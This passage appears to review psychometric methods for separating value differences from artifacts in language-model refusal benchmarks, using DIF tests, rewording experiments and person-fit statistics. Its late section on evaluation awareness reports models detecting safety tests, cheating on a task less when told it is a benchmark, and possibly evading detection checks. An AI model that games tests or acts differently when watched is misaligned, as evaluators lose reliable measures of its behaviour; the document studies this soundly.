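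Mixing probabilities with yes-or-no records can create a false gap between models. For 22 models in two public collections of results, yes-or-no records tended to give higher ability estimates than probabilities did. Much of the difference disappeared when Takayama and Shimizu replaced each probability with the model's most probable option. Companies often withhold probabilities for closed models, so researchers who used probabilities for open-weight models and yes-or-no records for closed ones could mistake an effect of the data type for a difference between the two groups of models.

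### Testing prompts in groups

With a small pool of models, we can detect smaller differences across a group of prompts than on a single prompt. If two developers have 21 and 11 equally strict models that refuse about half the time, the standard error of the gap between the developers on one prompt is 0.5 × √(1/21 + 1/11) ≈ 0.19, so a gap has to be about 52 percentage points for an 80% chance of detection. On the average of 25 prompts, the number of harassment prompts in HarmBench, a gap of about 10 points is enough.

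That assumes the answers are unrelated once strictness is known. If they correlate at 0.027, the average that Zhang and colleagues found within MultiJail's categories of harm, the detectable gap rises to about 13 points. It would rise further if each group included related models.

Researchers have to choose the groups, such as all prompts that contain "kill" or all prompts about copyright, before looking at the results. They also have to match the models on prompts outside the group, or the matching will remove the gap they are testing for. The test produces one result for the whole group, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Losing prompt-level detail matters less when looking for value differences, because a claim about values concerns a kind of request rather than a single prompt.

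Luo and colleagues estimate such group effects separately for each model. They analyzed 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, grouped questions that share a correct answer, such as "Yes" or "A", and gave each model an adjustment for each group. Two models differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but leaving out the adjustments moved their ranks hundreds of places in opposite directions. A refusal study could group prompts by a shared word or target, but it would have far fewer models to estimate the effects from.

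### Simulated cutoffs

The standard cutoffs for DIF tests rely on approximations that can fail in small groups. Stewart and colleagues' simulated cutoffs avoid those approximations, which helps control false flags but doesn't make real differences easier to detect. The accuracy of these cutoffs depends on the accuracy of the fitted formula used in the simulation.

The same kind of simulation can measure the test's power. Researchers can add a gap of known size on some prompts and count how often the test flags it. If it rarely does, an absence of flags is weak evidence that no gap of that size exists. Researchers can also give related models shared reactions to prompts to see how much higher the cutoff should be.

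Stewart and colleagues call their minimum of eight models per developer pragmatic and do not claim it is a validated requirement. They kept the simple tests because it is unclear whether estimating prompts separately for each developer, choosing anchors and calculating uncertainty work with small groups of related models. They cite Botter (2026) on these open problems and add that the simple tests face them too. They also decided against scoring answers in several grades, which would have required estimating more thresholds per prompt from the same 81 models.

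## Once a prompt or target is flagged, how can a value be told from an artifact?

When a test flags a prompt, a group of prompts or a target, something besides overall strictness is affecting the refusals, but the flag doesn't show what. Wallin and Huang therefore divide the work into two stages. The first uses statistics to establish that an item functions differently, and the second uses judgement about the item's content to explain why.

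Suppose models A and B are equally strict overall, but when each is asked many times, "How do I set up my 15-year-old daughter's phone so that I can spy on her messages?", A refuses 80% of the time and B 20%. A may be reacting to the word "spy", which would be an artifact, or it may give more weight than B does to the privacy of the person being watched, which would be a value difference. The refusal rates on this prompt would be the same in either case.

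### Can experts explain flagged questions?

In human testing, the usual next step is to ask experts to read the flagged questions, but they often can't explain why the questions were flagged. In *Using differential item functioning to evaluate potential bias*, Hope, Adamson and colleagues (2018) tested 2,773 questions from a British exam for doctors, comparing men with women and white with non-white candidates. Eight questions showed medium or large DIF. Ten clinicians reviewed the eight, knowing only that each showed DIF, and none could convincingly explain any of them.

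Some of the eight may have been false alarms, since none passed the strictest correction for the 5,546 tests that Hope and colleagues ran. But chance is unlikely to explain all the weaker flags, because 217 tests were significant at the 1% level and chance alone would produce about 55.

Reviewers find it easier to explain why a question was flagged than to predict that it will be. *Grade-Related Differential Item Functioning in General English Proficiency Test-Kids Listening* describes two teachers who read a children's English test and found no question that would favor either of two school grades. After learning which questions the analysis had flagged, they suggested that four of them used a grammatical structure the younger children might not have learned yet, but they couldn't explain the rest. A review of health questionnaires, *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related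 quality of life instruments*, notes that studies in education have typically found little agreement between expert reviews and DIF statistics.

Refusals may be even harder to explain by reading the prompts. *Using Corpus Analyses to Help Address the DIF Interpretation* points out that when people grade essays, DIF can come from the task, the scoring rules, the graders, the essays or a combination of these. Refusal studies have the same problem because a judge labels each answer.

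Testers disagree about whether to keep a flagged question when nobody can explain the flag. Hope and colleagues removed all eight from the exam. A study by the American testing organization ACT, *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* (2020), supports keeping questions with slight to moderate DIF if reviewers find no cause for bias. For refusals, dropping every flagged prompt would be a mistake when the aim is to find value differences, because those prompts are the most likely to show them.

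Unlike examiners, researchers can give an AI model hundreds of versions of one question in separate conversations, so that no answer affects the next. Once they have checked that the judge labeled the answers correctly and that the refusals came from the model rather than a filter, they can test an explanation by experiment.

### Same meaning, new wording

The first test is to rewrite the request without changing what it asks for. For example, "read her messages without her noticing" keeps the secrecy of the original but drops "spy". If A's refusals fall to B's level, the word caused the gap. If they stay near 80%, the cause is something both versions share.

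The table shows the refusal rates to expect if one feature multiplies A's odds of refusing by 16, enough to raise a refusal rate from 20% to 80%. The last row applies to the third test.

| Request | B | A, if "spy" is the cause | A, if secret monitoring is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Same meaning without "spy" | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Set up the phone "so that nobody can spy on her messages" | 5% | 46% | 5% |
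| New request: read a son's diary in secret | 30% | 30% | 87% |

Real results will often fall in between, with both explanations partly right. If A refuses the reworded request 55% of the time, the word multiplies its odds of refusing by about 3.3, and the remaining difference multiplies them by about 4.9.

One rewrite of the prompt is not enough, because the new words can also affect whether a model refuses. Someone who doesn't know the hypothesis should check that each rewrite keeps the original meaning, since many of the swaps in the trigger-word experiments did not. Detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 80% to 60% takes about 80 answers to each version, but fewer than ten are enough to detect a fall from 80% to 20%.

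If a model's answers change slightly when questions are reworded, they may still reflect a value, because people also answer reworded questions somewhat differently. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models and 150 Americans original and reworded versions of questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Most models were as consistent as could be expected from the human answers.

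### Same wording, new meaning

The second test changes the meaning but keeps as many of the words as possible. A request to set up the daughter's phone "so that nobody can spy on her messages" still contains "spy" but asks for help protecting her privacy. If A still refuses it far more often than B, A isn't responding to the request's purpose.

This version also tests a third explanation, that A is wary of any request involving a child's phone. Such wariness would keep A's refusals high when "spy" is removed, just as a concern for privacy would. But it might also lead A to refuse the protective request, which a model concerned about privacy should help with.

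Researchers can also vary the relevant feature gradually, such as the daughter's age. Suppose both models usually help the parent of a 6-year-old and usually refuse the parent of a 25-year-old, but A starts refusing at 13 and B at 17. In that case, both models share a concern for privacy but differ over the age at which it outweighs the parent's wishes. This claim is more precise than "A values privacy more" and easier to disprove.

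Changing the daughter's age can change the law as well as the privacy at stake, since secretly reading an adult's messages may be illegal where monitoring a child's is legal. Keeping her age fixed and having her agree to the monitoring helps show whether consent matters.

### Predicting refusals on new prompts

The researchers, like the teachers who knew which questions were flagged, now have an explanation that fits what they have already seen. The third test is to write down predictions for new prompts before collecting any answers.

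The most useful new prompts are those for which the explanations predict different refusal rates. A request to secretly read a son's diary raises a privacy problem without using the word "spy", while a request to summarize a spy novel uses the word but raises no such problem. If A refuses the diary request in 17 of 20 answers (85%), that is close to the 87% expected from a concern about secret monitoring. If A reacted only to the word "spy", the chance of at least 17 refusals would be less than one in a million.

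That still answers the question for only one new request, which may have its own quirks. To support a claim about privacy in general, researchers need dozens of requests, covering employers, partners and landlords as well as parents, and the gap should appear in most of them. If it appears only in requests about phones, they can narrow the claim to phones, but then they need new predictions and new prompts to test it.

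Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence before anyone bases important safety claims on benchmark scores. They want scores to predict later behavior and agree with other measures of the same trait. They write that safety research has barely begun to collect such evidence.

### Changing the answer format

The fourth test changes how the models respond. Researchers could ask A and B to choose between two draft replies to the parent, one with instructions and one that suggests talking to the daughter first. They could also give the models access to a simulated phone and record whether each model changes its settings. If A holds back more often than B in every format, the difference is probably broad. If the gap appears in only one format, the claim should be limited to that format, and the gap matters most if people use the models that way.

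How models rank can depend on the question format. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked models about their own behavior, using statements to rate and short scenarios with four options. The two formats were meant to measure the same tendencies, but their rankings of the models were unrelated (average correlation −0.07).

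Even the order of the options can change a model's answers. When Jung and colleagues reversed it, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism one. Any multiple-choice version of the test should therefore use both orders.

The researchers should also read the answers in which B complied. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six leading models 100 requests that told them to leave ethical considerations out of their reasoning. GPT-5 refused 16 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 8, which makes GPT-5 look twice as resistant. But Opus openly objected to another 17 while completing them, compared with 5 for GPT-5. Counting both refusals and objections, Opus resisted 25 requests and GPT-5 resisted 21, a difference small enough to be chance.

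The same could be true of the request about the daughter's phone. If B usually gives the instructions but first urges the parent to tell her, its answers reflect the same concern as A's but act on it differently. Labeling the answers only "refused" or "complied" would hide the shared concern.

### Comparing refusals with the developer's rules

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. Suppose A's developer tells its models not to help anyone monitor another person in secret, while B's developer lets parents decide for children under 18. The gap then matches the rules and is probably intended.

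If neither developer mentions monitoring, A's refusals may be an unintended result of training. They can still express a value difference as defined here, because the definition depends on what the model does, not what its developer wanted. If A's developer explicitly allows parents to monitor their children, A is failing to follow its developer's rules, and the first four tests may show why.

This comparison comes last because published rules are evidence of what a developer intends, and a model may not follow them. Someone who knows the rules may also read them into an ambiguous refusal. If a model's response to one flagged prompt matches a rule, that is weak evidence, but it is stronger if the model also follows the rule's exceptions. In this example, A should refuse to help a husband secretly read his wife's messages but agree to help if she has consented.

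### Do questionnaires and behavior agree?

A quicker approach would be to ask the models about their values. Contreras tested this on 25 models from 17 developers. Each model answered 300 questions about habits such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, and answered every question 30 times. The models also wrote 2,500 answers to everyday prompts. Three language models rated all 2,500, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

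The questionnaire answers formed five consistent traits, including guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests. People and the language-model judges broadly agreed about which models were guarded (correlation 0.63). The models' self-descriptions did not match the human ratings (correlation −0.14, 95% interval −0.49 to 0.16). Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded.

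Across all five traits, the average correlation between self-description and human ratings was 0.09. Noise in the ratings can't explain the result for guardedness, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.76. The questionnaire was highly consistent despite the low average correlation, so consistency alone doesn't show that a test measures how a model behaves.

Jung and colleagues found something similar with established psychological scales. They compared 16 models' sexism scores with the wording of their reference letters for men and women, their racism scores with the neighborhoods they recommended to white and Black users, and their morality scores with their advice on everyday dilemmas. Models with lower sexism and racism scores tended to behave worse in these tasks, and the correlations for morality were negative or only weakly positive.

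Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (correlation 0.47), as people do. Two questionnaires can therefore agree even when neither predicts behavior. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people may trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not.

Both studies have limits. Correlations based on 16 or 25 models are imprecise, Jung and colleagues used only one task for each trait, and a list of gendered words is a rough measure of sexism in a letter. But neither study supports inferring a model's values from a questionnaire.

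Refusals have an advantage over questionnaires because they are behavior, but they can mislead in the same way. A benchmark's requests to insult a group are explicit, like the statements on a sexism scale, and a model that refuses all of them could still recommend worse neighborhoods to members of that group. Equal refusal rates for two targets therefore don't show equal treatment. A claim about how a model values different groups also needs evidence from the requests it answers.

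Contreras also counted phrases typical of refusals in the everyday answers, but discarded the measure because people rated models that used more of these phrases as less guarded (−0.42). This result casts doubt on phrase counts, but not on refusals labeled by a careful judge.

### When a model suspects a test

All five follow-up tests assume that a model treats test prompts like ordinary requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found reasons to doubt this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models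 are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, which had the highest refusal rate on RefusalBench, can also tell when they are being evaluated.

A model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness from invariance, which means behaving the same way with or without that suspicion. Anthropic asks for invariance in its published principles for Claude. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, however, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that suspicion of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company says little about how far such choices change, or in which direction.

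One small experiment directly measured how telling models about a test changes their behavior, though for cheating instead of refusing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task they could complete by cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs normally and in 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The older Fable 5.1 went from 57% to 53%. The gap between the models therefore doubled, from 23 points to 46. peralice calls the result very tentative, but it shows how suspicion of a test could create or enlarge a gap that looks like a difference in values.

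For refusals, researchers can check this by placing the same request in different contexts. The question about the daughter's phone could appear alone, as in a benchmark, or late in an ordinary conversation about phone plans. If A refuses 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, while B stays at 20%, most of the original gap depends on the context. The conversation may also make the parent seem more trustworthy, so researchers need to test several conversations.

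### Checking a model's pattern of refusals

The person-fit statistic, which compares a model's refusals with those expected from its strictness, offers another check. The calculation starts with

l = Σ [x × ln(P) + (1 − x) × ln(1 − P)],

where x is 1 if the model refused a prompt and 0 if it complied, and P is the chance of refusal predicted from the model's strictness. The standardized version is

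l_z = (l − E)/SD,

where E and SD are the average and standard deviation of l for a model that follows the formula. A strongly negative l_z means that the pattern is unlikely.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of refusing each of five prompts and a 10% chance of refusing each of five others. If it refuses exactly the first five, l_z is about 1.1. If it refuses three of the first five and two of the others, it still refuses five prompts, but l_z is about −3.2.

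In tests by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the person-fit statistic detected selective changes much better than uniform ones, which mostly shift the strictness estimate. Uniform changes typically moved that estimate by 1.69 units, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for selective ones. Combining person-fit with an earlier strictness estimate detected at least 94% of the altered runs.

That solution needs an earlier estimate, made when the model behaved normally. If a model suspects nearly every test and always becomes more cautious, no such estimate exists, and its caution can't be distinguished from strictness. Invariance tests can't find an artifact shared by every prompt for the same reason. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also didn't show that their checks would catch a model trained to evade them.

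The cutoff also produces false alarms, because it is set to flag 10% of ordinary models. If 5% of models changed their behavior selectively and the statistic detected all of them, only about a third of the flagged models would be real cases (5% out of 14.5%).

A poor fit can also come from unusual strictness about one subject, such as privacy, rather than suspicion. Researchers then have to find which prompts caused the poor fit and rewrite them, as they would a prompt flagged by a DIF test.
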